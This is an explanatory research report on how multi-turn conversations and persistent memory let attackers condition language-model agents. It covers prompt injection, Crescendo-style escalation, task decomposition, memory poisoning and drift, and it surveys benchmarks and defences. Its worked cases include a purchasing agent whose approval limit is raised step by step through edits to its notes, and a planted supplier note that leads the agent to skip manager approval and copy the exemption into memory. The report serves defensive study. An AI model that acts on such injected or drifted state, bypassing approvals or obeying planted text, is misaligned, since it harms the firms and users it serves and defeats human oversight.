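# Multi-turn conditioning of language-model agents, and the use of temporal aggregation and rollback against it

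## What a conditioning campaign is and what it can change in an agent

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model plans steps, uses tools and acts on outside systems. It can search a mailbox, edit a file or place an order. A turn is one message to the agent and its reply. A session is a series of turns in one conversation, which the system clears when the session ends. Many agents also keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat themselves. An attacker can use both the conversation and the notes to change how the agent behaves, through many small interactions that each look harmless. Researchers study how this influence builds up, how to detect it, and whether an operator can undo it by returning the agent to an earlier state.

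### The parts of an agent

Five parts of an agent determine what it does next. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they encode its general abilities and any caution its developer trained into it. The instructions are text that the developer, or the business running the agent, puts before every conversation. The conversation context is everything the model reads in the current session: the user's messages, its own replies and the results its tools return. Persistent state is anything that remains after a session and affects later ones, such as memory notes, saved skills and files. The tools are the programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service.

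*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between these parts formally. At step *t*, the agent chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its current observation *o*ₜ and its stored state *S*ₜ. An update rule Φ then produces the next state: *S*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*S*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Someone who controls only the observations can therefore influence the stored state, and through it the agent's actions in sessions where that person is absent.

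How far a user or an outside document can reach depends on the part.

| Part | Can a user alter it? | Can an outside document alter it? | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, only those who train or supply the model | No | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Instructions | Not normally, unless the agent keeps them in files it can edit | Only by the same route | Until someone edits them |
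| Conversation context | Yes, directly | Yes, once a tool fetches it | Until the session ends |
| Persistent state | Yes, through what the agent records | Yes, through what the agent records | Until someone corrects or deletes it |
| Tools | Not the program, only when and how the agent calls it | Not the program, only when and how the agent calls it | As long as the context or state behind it |

The exception in the second row occurs in OpenClaw, the personal-assistant agent that Xu and colleagues tested. OpenClaw keeps its persistent state in text files, one of which holds the agent's core instructions. When Xu and colleagues scored harmful changes, they gave the highest weight to that file, long-term memory and the defaults for tool use, and less to the files on the agent's identity and on the user.

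Outside documents can influence agents because agents are poor at tracking where text comes from. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes the intended order of authority in a typical deployment as developer, operator, user, and then environment, which includes everything a tool returns. Most agents do not enforce this order. Text from a web page enters the same context as the user's request, with no mark that it deserves less trust, and can then move into memory. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports tests on nine open-weight models of attacks in which an instruction in a retrieved document enters memory in one session and takes effect in a later one. Seven of the 115 planned comparisons were dropped because the attack never succeeded in them, even with no defence in place. Products in daily use have had this weakness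 too. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security foundation OWASP, reports that Cisco researchers found a routine developer workflow in the coding agent Claude Code that could leave a lasting injection behind.

None of this changes the model's weights. *Agent Drift* (2026), a study of agents that work together over long periods, points out that behaviour can degrade without retraining, and concludes that safety work aimed only at training will miss this degradation.

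### The definition, and an invented case

A conditioning campaign is a planned series of interactions that shifts an agent's behaviour by small steps. The campaign changes the agent itself, so a rough test is whether the same request from the same person gets a different response afterwards than it would have got before. Xu and colleagues similarly say that an interaction poisons an agent's stored state if the agent is more prone to a security failure on some later observation with the new state *S*ₜ₊₁ than with the previous state *S*ₜ. A campaign that works through memory is a chain of such transitions, each of which may be too slight to matter on its own.

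In an invented example, a purchasing agent buys supplies for a small firm, and its memory holds a note that orders above £500 need a manager's approval. Sessions 1 to 10 are ordinary business. In each of sessions 11 to 20, something in the conversation leads the agent to rewrite the note with a limit 20% higher than before. The limit reaches £600 in session 11, about £1,037 in session 14, £1,792 in session 17 and £3,096 in session 20. In session 21, the agent lets an order for £2,900 through without a manager seeing it, although it would have stopped the same order in session 10.

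The limit has risen more than sixfold, but comparing the old and new notes in any single session would have shown a rise of only one fifth, which is not unusual for a firm's spending limit. One line of persistent state has changed, while the weights, instructions and tools have not. The case assumes that the limit is stored only in a note the agent can rewrite. Payment software with its own £500 cap would refuse the order regardless of the note.

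### Injection, decomposition and drift

Prompt injection is the best-known attack on agents. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes it as an attack in which text that an attacker controls, inside a web page, an email or a tool's output, takes over the agent. One injection can do lasting damage. In Chu's example, a customer-support agent reads a doctored receipt and stores a note to approve one customer's refunds above $500 without checks. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the note in an unrelated session and pays out a fraudulent $2,000. The log of each session looks routine. Still, the attacker changed the memory only once, and a manager who happened to read the note would see that it was wrong and delete it. The purchasing agent's memory never contains a line like that. A campaign may well use injections to deliver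 its steps, so it differs from a single injection mainly in the number and size of the changes, rather than in the channel.

Repeated attacks amount to a conditioning campaign only if the agent retains something from earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model had up to 15 attempts against an agent that started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first attempt was counted, and in 7.9–16.8% when all 15 were. The attacker could learn from the agent's earlier replies, but the agent had no memory of them, so they could not have conditioned it.

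Decomposition is harder to distinguish from conditioning, and confusing the two does more damage. As *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes it, the attacker splits a harmful task *X* into harmless-looking sub-tasks *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, collects the model's answer to each, and works out *X* from the answers. Because every sub-task is benign, the attack can work without tricking the model or changing the agent.

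The purchasing agent is vulnerable to this too. Someone who wants £3,000 of goods without approval can place six £500 orders. The note still reads £500, every order complies with it, and inspecting the memory would reveal nothing wrong. A monitor that totalled the week's orders would catch the scheme. In the conditioning campaign, the evidence is in the successive versions of the note, and the orders may look normal until the expensive one arrives, so a detector built for either attack can miss the other.

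Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, approaches the same distinction by asking what accumulates when the conversation resets after every session. Changes may accumulate in the agent's memory, or in a file or database row that a tool can modify. In what he calls a mosaic attack, the attacker collects the answers to hundreds of innocent questions, which together reveal something like a firm's internal network. He labels some of his 26 attack types "accumulate", meaning that each stage builds on the one before, and others "compose", meaning that separate fragments form an attack only when combined. Eleven types carry the first label and thirteen the second, with two carrying both.

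The labels do not correspond exactly to conditioning and decomposition. Fragments can also combine inside the agent. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack in which individually innocuous memory entries form a harmful set. Harmless-looking pieces therefore do not prove decomposition, because the distinction depends on where they are combined. Real attackers also mix methods. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an agent carried out roughly 80–90% of an intrusion. Azarafrooz attributes the campaign's success mainly to decomposition, since each step looked benign. But the attackers had also convinced the agent, across many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing, which is closer to conditioning.

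Much of the research on detection concerns decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formalises both direct harm, where a single message is enough to carry out a harmful intent, and decomposition, where the requests may be spread across many messages, tools and outside agents. In its harder test set, every second request is benign and unrelated to the goal. A high score on that set shows that a monitor can infer a harmful goal from scattered requests, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a gradual rise in a spending limit.

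Unplanned drift can change an agent in the same way as conditioning, but without anyone planning it. Suppose the firm's staff grumble about approvals, and the agent, trying to be helpful, keeps noting a slightly more generous limit. Xu and colleagues tested for this kind of drift with 24-turn everyday conversations that contained no attack, and matched versions with a single injected item. They scored the changes to stored state for weaker authorisation, wider tool use and unchecked autonomy, with higher scores being worse. The everyday conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66 depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 they scored 5.47, and the four injected versions scored between 5.03 and 5.96, so the injected item made little difference to the score.

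That result is limited because a language model wrote the conversations and the score measures only what the agent wrote down, not any harm it did later. A further test seeded with real user interactions also found the risk. If the result holds, an altered memory is weak evidence of an attacker, and a defence that looks for hostile intent will miss a good part of the problem. An attacker who plans still has advantages over chance, because they can pick which note to move and stop once it is high enough.

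### How long an attack takes

Chu sorts attacks by how long the harmful content takes to have an effect after it is planted. The classes apply to the purchasing agent as follows.

| Class | Gap between planting and effect | What it would look like in the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| T1, one call | None: both fall within a single run of the model | A doctored price quote triggers an order at once |
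| T2, one session | Ends before the session does | An early message distorts the plan, and the order goes out some turns later |
| T3, across sessions | Spans at least one session boundary, by way of memory | The agent stores a false limit and applies it in a later session |
| T4a, slow deviation | Open-ended, with no single planted item | The limit creeps up through one-sided experience |
| T4b, hidden trigger | Until a trigger appears, if it ever does | Someone trained the model to skip approval on seeing a certain phrase |

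A conditioning campaign that stays inside one conversation belongs to T2. One that runs through memory is harder to classify. Chu defines T3 around a payload that the agent stores in one session and uses in another. The purchasing case has no such payload, and its harm comes from the combined effect of ten edits, which resembles T4a. But each edit is a write to memory and leaves a trace, as in T3. Chu assigns doubtful cases to the faster class, so this case counts as T3, although it develops gradually like T4a. Chu expects slow deviation to show up only in monitoring over hundreds of sessions, long after a ten-session campaign would have ended. Hidden triggers in the weights are a separate subject because users can't put them there by talking to the agent.

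Research has concentrated on fast attacks. Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of attack surfaces and time classes, some in more than one cell. Of the 144 placements, 63 were in T1 and 42 in T2, compared with 21 in T3 and 18 in T4. One person did the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the skew toward fast attacks is clear enough. Chu also found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks tested T3 or T4, and concluded that progress against slow attacks could not be measured. That conclusion was soon out of date, because Azarafrooz released a benchmark of cross-session attacks in the same month, April 2026, and Xu and colleagues released theirs in May.

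### Where to put the defence

People who accept this account of the problem disagree about where to act. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* describes most proposals as hardening each individual judgement, by keeping untrusted text away from the model, training it to rank its sources of instruction or placing a firewall in front of its tools. Azarafrooz favours temporal aggregation, which combines evidence from many turns or sessions into one judgement, because an attack may not be evident in any single message. Xu and colleagues would review each change to persistent state as the agent writes it, before the change can become a default. Others expect some attacks to get through any checks, so they rely on rollback, which returns all or part of the agent's state to an earlier version.

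## Whether a long conversation changes the model or only gives an attacker more tries

In most tests that compare long conversations with single messages, attackers succeed more often in the long conversations. Researchers explain this in two ways. The conditioning account holds that earlier turns change what the model does next, because its past replies are part of its input and it tends to stay consistent with them. The resampling account holds that the model is much the same at turn ten as at turn one, and the attacker succeeds more often because they have had ten tries instead of one.

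The answer affects which defences are worth building. If attacks in long conversations succeed mainly because earlier turns change how the model responds, an operator can protect the agent by clearing the conversation or repeating its original instructions. If they succeed mainly because the attacker gets more tries, clearing the conversation achieves little, since the attacker can continue in a new one. The operator would then do better to count each user's attempts.

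### How a model's replies affect its later ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text in its context, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for whole turns. When a user sends the message *q*ₜ, the reply is *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *M* is the model and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation before that message. The message and reply then join the history: *H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ {(*q*ₜ, *r*ₜ)}. The model *M* stays the same throughout, but each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

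Suppose a user asks the purchasing agent to approve a £510 order, which is over its £500 limit, because the extra £10 is only postage, and the agent agrees. At the next turn, the model reads a transcript in which an assistant has already made one exception. Because the model learned to predict text from documents in which people mostly behave consistently, it is now more likely to agree to £540 than it would be in an empty conversation. If it agrees, the transcript will contain two exceptions. Refusing the £510 order would have made it less likely to agree to £540, because the transcript would show an assistant that keeps to the limit.

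The best-known early demonstrations date from 2024. In many-shot prompting, described by Anil and colleagues, the attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying, which makes the model more likely to comply. The attacker sends all the examples at once, so extra tries cannot explain the effect. Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, uses a real conversation that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards something the model would refuse if asked directly.

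Crescendo still works on many models, though less well on at least one newer one. Zhang and colleagues re-ran it on 159 harmful requests, with at most ten interactions each, and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. It succeeded on 67.3% of the requests with GPT-4o and 63.5% with Llama-3-70B, but only 18.3% with GPT-5. They caution that results for commercial models may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself. *PsychoPass* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.6% across four open-weight models, ranging from 48% to 81%.

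None of these success rates shows that the earlier turns caused the later compliance. Testing that requires changing the history while keeping the final request the same. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by inserting a refusal at different points in the history. Compliance with the final request fell each time, and it fell most when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening exchange. The number of tries was the same in every version, so resampling cannot explain the difference. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the size of the effect may differ in current models.

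The same result works against an attacker who repeats a refused request in one conversation, because each refusal stays in the context and makes the next request less likely to succeed. An attacker who only wants more tries would therefore do better to start a new conversation each time. Staying in one conversation helps only if the intermediate turns produce concessions instead of refusals.

### What the resampling account predicts

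The main statement of the resampling account comes from Yang and colleagues. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, a paper on detecting attacks, summarises them as finding that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn ones, with success following

*S*(*k*) = *A* − *B*·*e*^(−*ck*).

*S*(*k*) is the share of attacks that have succeeded after *k* attempts, and *e* is about 2.718. *A* is the ceiling that this share approaches as attempts increase, and it can be below 100% because the model may never comply with some requests. *B* is the difference between that ceiling and the share at zero attempts, since *S*(0) = *A* − *B*. If *S*(0) is zero, *B* equals *A*. The rate *c* determines how quickly *S*(*k*) approaches *A* as attempts increase.

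Independent attempts produce this shape. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which equals *e*^(−*ck*) with *c* = −ln(1 − *p*). For example, suppose an attacker can achieve 70% of their goals given enough attempts, so *A* = *B* = 0.7, and let *c* = 0.4. Each attempt at one of those goals then has a 33% chance of success.

| Attempts (*k*) | Share of goals achieved | Added by the latest attempt |
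|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 38.5% | 15.5 points |
| 5 | 60.5% | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 68.7% | 0.6 points |

The attacker's success rate almost triples between the first attempt and the tenth, although the model has not changed. Jain and colleagues found a similar rise in contests against agents with no memory of earlier attempts, but their attacker learned as it went, so its attempts were not independent.

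A good fit to the curve is weak evidence for resampling, because conditioning can produce much the same shape. If a conversation gradually makes a model more compliant, up to some limit, success will also climb and then level off. In *PsychoPass*, for example, successful Crescendo attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight turns the test allowed. Setting *A* = *B* = 0.82 and *c* = 0.24 reproduces both the overall success rate of about 70% and the average of 3.3 turns, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can nearly always match two observations.

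A more informative measure is the hazard, the chance of success at each turn among conversations that have not yet succeeded. Under resampling, the hazard stays constant for any one goal but falls for a mixture of goals, because the easy ones succeed early and drop out. In the worked case, it falls from 23% at the first attempt to 20% at the second and 17% at the third. A hazard that rose from turn to turn would suggest that the conversation was having an effect.

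Counting an attacker's tries requires deciding what counts as a try. In the opening turns of a Crescendo attack, the attacker does not ask for anything harmful, so those turns cannot succeed on their own. If they help the attacker, they do so through what they add to the conversation history. The resampling account, in which a long conversation only gives the attacker more tries, fits best when the attacker makes essentially the same request at every turn.

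### Tests on agents that use tools

Most of this work concerns chatbots, where an attack succeeds if the chatbot produces harmful text. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether long interactions could make agents take harmful actions. The benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as an office workspace and an online shop. One language model plans each attack, a second carries it out and adapts to what the agent does, and a third judges whether it worked.

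Two of the five attack types are relevant to the dispute. In objective drifting, the user is honest and the attacker controls what the agent reads. For example, a shopping agent told to favour low prices might read product descriptions that repeatedly promote other considerations, such as brand, until it chooses by those instead. These attacks last up to 15 turns. In intent hijacking, the user is the attacker and has up to seven turns to persuade the agent to do a task it would refuse if asked directly.

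Jiang and colleagues also tested two defences against each type of attack. Against objective drifting, they tested repeating the user's task at every round and, separately, running a classifier over the text that tools returned. Against intent hijacking, they tested adding a safety reminder to the agent's instructions and, separately, running a classifier over the user's messages. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

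| Model | Drifting, no defence | Drifting, task repeated | Drifting, classifier | Hijacking, no defence | Hijacking, reminder | Hijacking, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 25.3 | 78.1 | 41.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 19.8 | 53.3 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 13.3 | 74.0 | 39.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 | 59.8 | 20.7 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 | 46.2 | 10.3 | 46.4 |
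| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 27.2 | 6.9 | 24.7 |

Objective drifting is close to what this report calls conditioning, because the agent ends up pursuing a different goal from its original one. All six models condition on their context, yet the success rate ranges from 5.3% to 92.2% across them. Next-token prediction therefore makes such drift possible but evidently does not determine how much occurs.

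Repeating the user's task cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 31.0%, which shows that the contents of the context matter a great deal. The result does less to decide between the two accounts, because a reminder could also work by making each separate try less likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues say that the individual pieces of injected text appear benign, but a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions stopped most of the attacks on four of the six models, so at least some of the pieces must have been recognisable one at a time. The figures cover only attacks, so they don't show how often the classifier would block harmless text.

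Tool chaining, the most effective attack in the benchmark, can work without changing the agent. The attacker guides the agent through a series of tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. Its success rate ranged from 73.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 96.3% against Qwen-3. The attack is close to decomposition, which suggests that long conversations also help attackers by leaving room to divide a task into smaller requests.

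Jiang and colleagues compared one-shot attacks with longer ones of up to five turns, using planted text meant to make the agent carry out an extra task alongside the user's. The longer attack succeeded more often on GPT-5.1 (21.5% against 2.1%) and GPT-4o (79.9% against 62.5%), but barely more often on Gemini 3 Flash, and neither version worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one-shot attack was a standard message, while the longer one adapted to the agent's behaviour. The two versions therefore differ in the number of tries and the skill of the attacker as well as the length of the history.

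A similar problem affects STING, the test presented in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, ICML 2026). It uses 44 harmful tasks for agents, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 scenarios. For each scenario, STING's attacker invents a harmless-seeming persona and a plan that splits the task into phases, then works through the phases with the agent. It can try up to ten plans, each in a separate conversation of up to ten turns. Each plan's score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many steps of the harmful task the agent completed, and STING keeps the highest score.

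| Model | One direct prompt | Best of up to 5 plans | Best of up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The scores for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly doubled, while the increase for Gemini 3 Flash was within the margin of error. EPFL's article *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules* reports that agents were in some cases twice as likely to complete harmful tasks, and quotes Tarun as surprised by the size of the effect. But the comparison is between the best result from up to 100 turns and the result of a single prompt. An attacker who sent ten different direct prompts and kept the best answer would probably have achieved some of the same gain.

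Talokar and colleagues' discovery curve is a useful way to show how much extra tries help an attacker. It plots the share of scenarios in which at least one plan has succeeded against the number of plans tried, which is *S*(*k*) with whole conversations as the attempts. They summarise the curve by adding up its values. In the worked case above, the sum over ten attempts would be 5.6 out of a possible 10, and a model that failed after fewer attempts would score higher even if its curve levelled off at the same value. The curve cannot separate conditioning from resampling, because each attempt is itself a conversation of up to ten turns.

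Whether extra turns and tries help an attacker depends on how the attacker uses them. Talokar and colleagues also adapted X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, and gave it up to five plans. It scored lower than the single direct prompt on all five models, with 27.0 against 35.1 on Qwen3-Next.

### Drift when nobody is attacking

An ordinary conversation contains no attack attempts, so a change in the model's behaviour has to come from the conversation itself. Most measurements concern persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developer or operator gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early example from a different Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

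Later work shows that drift depends on the subject and the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal activations move from the pattern typical of its assistant character. In three open-weight models, drift was most frequent in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The models generally stayed stable in coding conversations.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during coding work and none in others, which disagrees with *The Assistant Axis*. It takes real sessions with coding agents, one of them 1,242 turns long, saves copies at various points and asks each copy 25 test questions. A judge scores the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner). Across 23 models on one session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 points. The two papers may disagree because *The Assistant Axis* measures internal activity, while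 *ContextEcho* measures the style of the answers. The extreme length of the coding sessions could also matter.

These results show that a long history can change a model without any attacker. They are weaker evidence about safety, because an agent can stop sounding like an assistant without becoming more willing to waive a spending limit, and an agent that stays polite may still waive it. Xu and colleagues found that everyday conversations weakened the rules an agent had stored, which bears more directly on safety, but they measured notes that persist after the session ends.

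Developers can slow persona drift without clearing the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares five kinds of reminder with a control group across 1,200 simulated conversations. In the control group, the average score for keeping to the persona fell from 27.5 to 7.6. When reminders repeated the full persona description, timing made little difference. The score fell to 13.2 with reminders at fixed points and 12.9 with reminders sent only after drift had crossed a threshold. Wording mattered much more, as an instruction aimed at the behaviour that had slipped reduced the rate of decline by 87%, compared with 22–38% for repeating the whole persona or asking the model to reflect. *ContextEcho* also reports an intervention that restored the assistant's manner in the models tested without restarting the session.

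Instructions of this kind also help against attackers. In tests by Talokar and colleagues, a safety prompt lowered Qwen3-Next's score on harmful tasks by an average of 37.3% over seven languages, but it also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.8%. A filter that checked each user message lowered the harmful score by only 3.8% in English, and by less in the other languages. The safety prompt is not enough alone, because most of the harmful score remained.

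### What would settle the dispute

The cleanest test would give two groups of attackers the same model, goal and attempts, with one group working in a single conversation and the other starting a fresh conversation for each attempt. If both groups succeeded equally often, resampling would be enough to explain the results, without any effect from the conversation history.

As a hypothetical example of what the test could show, suppose an attempt in a fresh conversation succeeds 10% of the time. At least one of five such attempts then succeeds 41% of the time. If the five attempts share one conversation and earlier concessions raise the success rate from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the chance of at least one success is 68%. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely and the rate falls from 10% to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the chance is 27%. In all three cases, five attempts are more likely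 than one to produce a success, so that increase alone doesn't show whether the conversation changed the model's behavior.

Among recent studies, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) comes closest to this test. During a public competition, people sent 4,371 attacks to an agent that controlled payments in a simulated bank. Uchibeke then replayed each attack to 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full sequence of messages. Under the three policies that allowed payments to only some recipients, the final message alone led to a forbidden payment in 10 of 39,324 runs. The full sequence did so in 130 of 37,518 runs, roughly 14 times as often.

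Nearly all of the difference came from one family of attacks, which accounts for 112 of the 130 successes. In these, the attacker misled the model about what it had already checked. Without that family, there were 18 successes in 35,335 for full sequences and 9 in 37,140 for final messages, too few to support much of a conclusion. The history clearly mattered in the one family, but it worked by giving the model a false record. There is little sign that the models had become more willing to break the rules.

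The attempts were also unequal, because a full sequence gives the model several turns in which it might make a forbidden payment, and the final message alone gives it only one. The attackers had written their later messages in response to a different agent, so the replays could not adapt as a live attacker would. Uchibeke's employer has an interest in the payment check that the paper promotes, but these figures come from runs with the check switched off.

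*MultiBreak* (2026) compares one single-prompt attempt with one multi-turn attempt on the same set of harmful goals, and finds that the multi-turn attempts succeed more often. One program wrote the single prompts and the conversations came from another source, so the attacks may differ in quality. Each multi-turn attempt also contains several turns, any of which could count as a try.

Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks as their designers intended, with up to 50 interactions, and then limited each to ten interactions with no restarts. On GPT-5, the success rates of three attacks fell by between 20 and 35 percentage points. Much of their apparent strength had therefore come from extra searching. A fourth attack lost 5.7 points. Crescendo's rate was essentially unchanged, going from 24.1% to 24.8%, so its success does not seem to depend on tries beyond the first ten interactions.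 The experiment has no single-turn group, so it cannot show how much the conversation history contributed within those ten.

The evidence so far shows that a long conversation both changes the model's behavior and gives an attacker more tries. Turns are not independent draws, because refusals in the history change later answers and models drift even when nobody is attacking. Extra tries also account for a large part of the success of some multi-turn attacks. An attacker can combine the two effects by repeating whole conversations. When Zhang and colleagues did this, success rose with the number of runs, steeply at first for Crescendo's way of writing messages. An operator who clears the conversation after each failed attempt would stop concessions from building up, but would also delete the refusals that make the next attempt harder.

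## How influence survives from one session to the next

Clearing a conversation deletes any concessions an attacker has won in it, but not the agent's persistent state. If that state includes a harmful note, skill or file, the agent may act on it weeks later, in a session the attacker takes no part in. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an ordinary prompt injection works only while the injected text is in the agent's context, whereas memory poisoning needs just one successful write.

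### Four stages between planting and harm

A harmful item has to get through four stages to influence a later session. First, the agent writes it to persistent state. Second, the item survives while the agent summarises, merges and updates its notes. Third, the agent retrieves the item into its context in a later session. Fourth, the agent adopts the item, meaning that it changes a decision.

Suppose a supplier's web page falsely claims that the purchasing agent's firm has exempted the supplier from manager approval. The agent may ignore the claim or make a note of it. A later cleanup of its notes may delete that note or reword it so much that the claim is lost. When someone asks the agent to order from the supplier a month later, the agent may not look up the note. Even if it does, it may still ask the manager, or payment software with its own spending limit may refuse the order.

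The chance of harm in any one later session is therefore a product:

*P*(harm) = *w* · *k* · *r* · *a*

The chance that an item influences a later session is *w* × *k* × *r* × *a*, where *w* is the chance that the agent writes the item, *k* the chance that a written item survives, *r* the chance that the agent retrieves a surviving item, and *a* the chance that it adopts what it has retrieved. If all four are 0.7, the product is 24%. Cutting any one of them to 0.1 reduces it to 3.4%, so a defence that is strong at a single stage can prevent most of the influence.

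The agent writes the item once, but each new session gives it another chance to retrieve and adopt the item. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful decision over five sessions is 0.49 × (1 − 0.51⁵), or 47%, close to the 49% of items that are written and survive. Weak retrieval and a model that sometimes rejects what it retrieves therefore mostly delay the harm, unless something removes the item first.

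### Writing

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory. In the first, the agent reads an instruction to save something and follows it. In the second, the agent's instructions include a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies. The third is compaction, in which the agent condenses a conversation into a summary because the context is full or the session is ending. In the fourth, the agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable skill.

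Only the first channel requires text that looks like an instruction. A network guide that names the wrong website for re-entering a password reads like other office information, and an agent told to save useful facts may well save it. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary chat can also loosen an agent's stored rules, even without an attacker.

Dash and colleagues built the benchmark MPBench to measure how often such writes happen. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case gives the agent a task, such as dealing with an email or a file, and places one harmful text in the material for that task. The attacker cannot see the memory, change the agent's instructions or pose as the user. After the session, a judge model checks whether the memory now contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A second session then makes a related request, and the judge checks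 whether the agent's response reflects the stored instruction.

Dash and colleagues ran the benchmark on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open agent with long-term memory. Both used GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored" is the percentage of attacks that changed the memory, and "acted on" is the percentage of those that later influenced the agent.

| Route into memory | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, acted on | Hermes, stored | Hermes, acted on |
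|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Explicit instruction that depends on a user's reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Summary of the conversation | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Saving policy: false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Saving policy: false record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| New skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

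OpenClaw and Hermes differed most in storing false facts, which OpenClaw saved in 8.3% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%. Dash and colleagues attribute this gap to the agents' saving policies. Hermes saves freely and condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, while OpenClaw saves more conservatively. Both agents used the same model, so the operator's choice of what an agent may save evidently matters a good deal, and a narrow policy is the easiest protection at this stage.

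Filters on incoming text help less. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, flagged 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless cases. It caught 84.4% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. DataFilter flagged only 23.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 53.3% of harmless cases. Dash and colleagues conclude that content should be checked when the agent writes it to memory, because a false policy only looks wrong when someone compares it with what the agent is allowed to store.

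### Surviving, and making copies

Memory systems usually extract facts from an entry, link it to other entries, or fold it into a summary. Any of these steps can destroy a harmful item by accident, but they can also entrench it. Hermes revises its skills after using them, and Dash and colleagues warn that it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. It would then accept a harmful step as sound, and later revisions would build around that step. Dash and colleagues base this argument on Hermes's design, since a test with two sessions per case is too short to show a skill changing over many revisions.

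*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests longer runs. The researchers connected an agent to five open-source memory systems in turn and gave it series of tasks. Each task had a new session, but the memory carried over throughout the series. The attacker placed one harmful text in a tool's output, normally in the first task, and did nothing after that. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna and 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, with each series limited to one area, such as banking or travel.

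Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the harmful content can come back. They compare the memory before and after the session in which the content arrived, and label as an original every entry that now carries it. Persistence occurs when the agent later retrieves an original. Propagation occurs when a later session writes the content into a new entry or rewrites a harmless entry to include it.

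The purchasing agent could produce a copy without further help. It retrieves the note about the exempt supplier, places an order without approval, and records that it ordered from this supplier and needed no approval. If a manager finds and deletes the original note, the second one remains, and it is more convincing because it reads like a record of how the firm does things.

The next table gives the shares for all later sessions in which the agent retrieved harmful content. The tuned attack is one that a second model repeatedly revised to suit the particular memory system.

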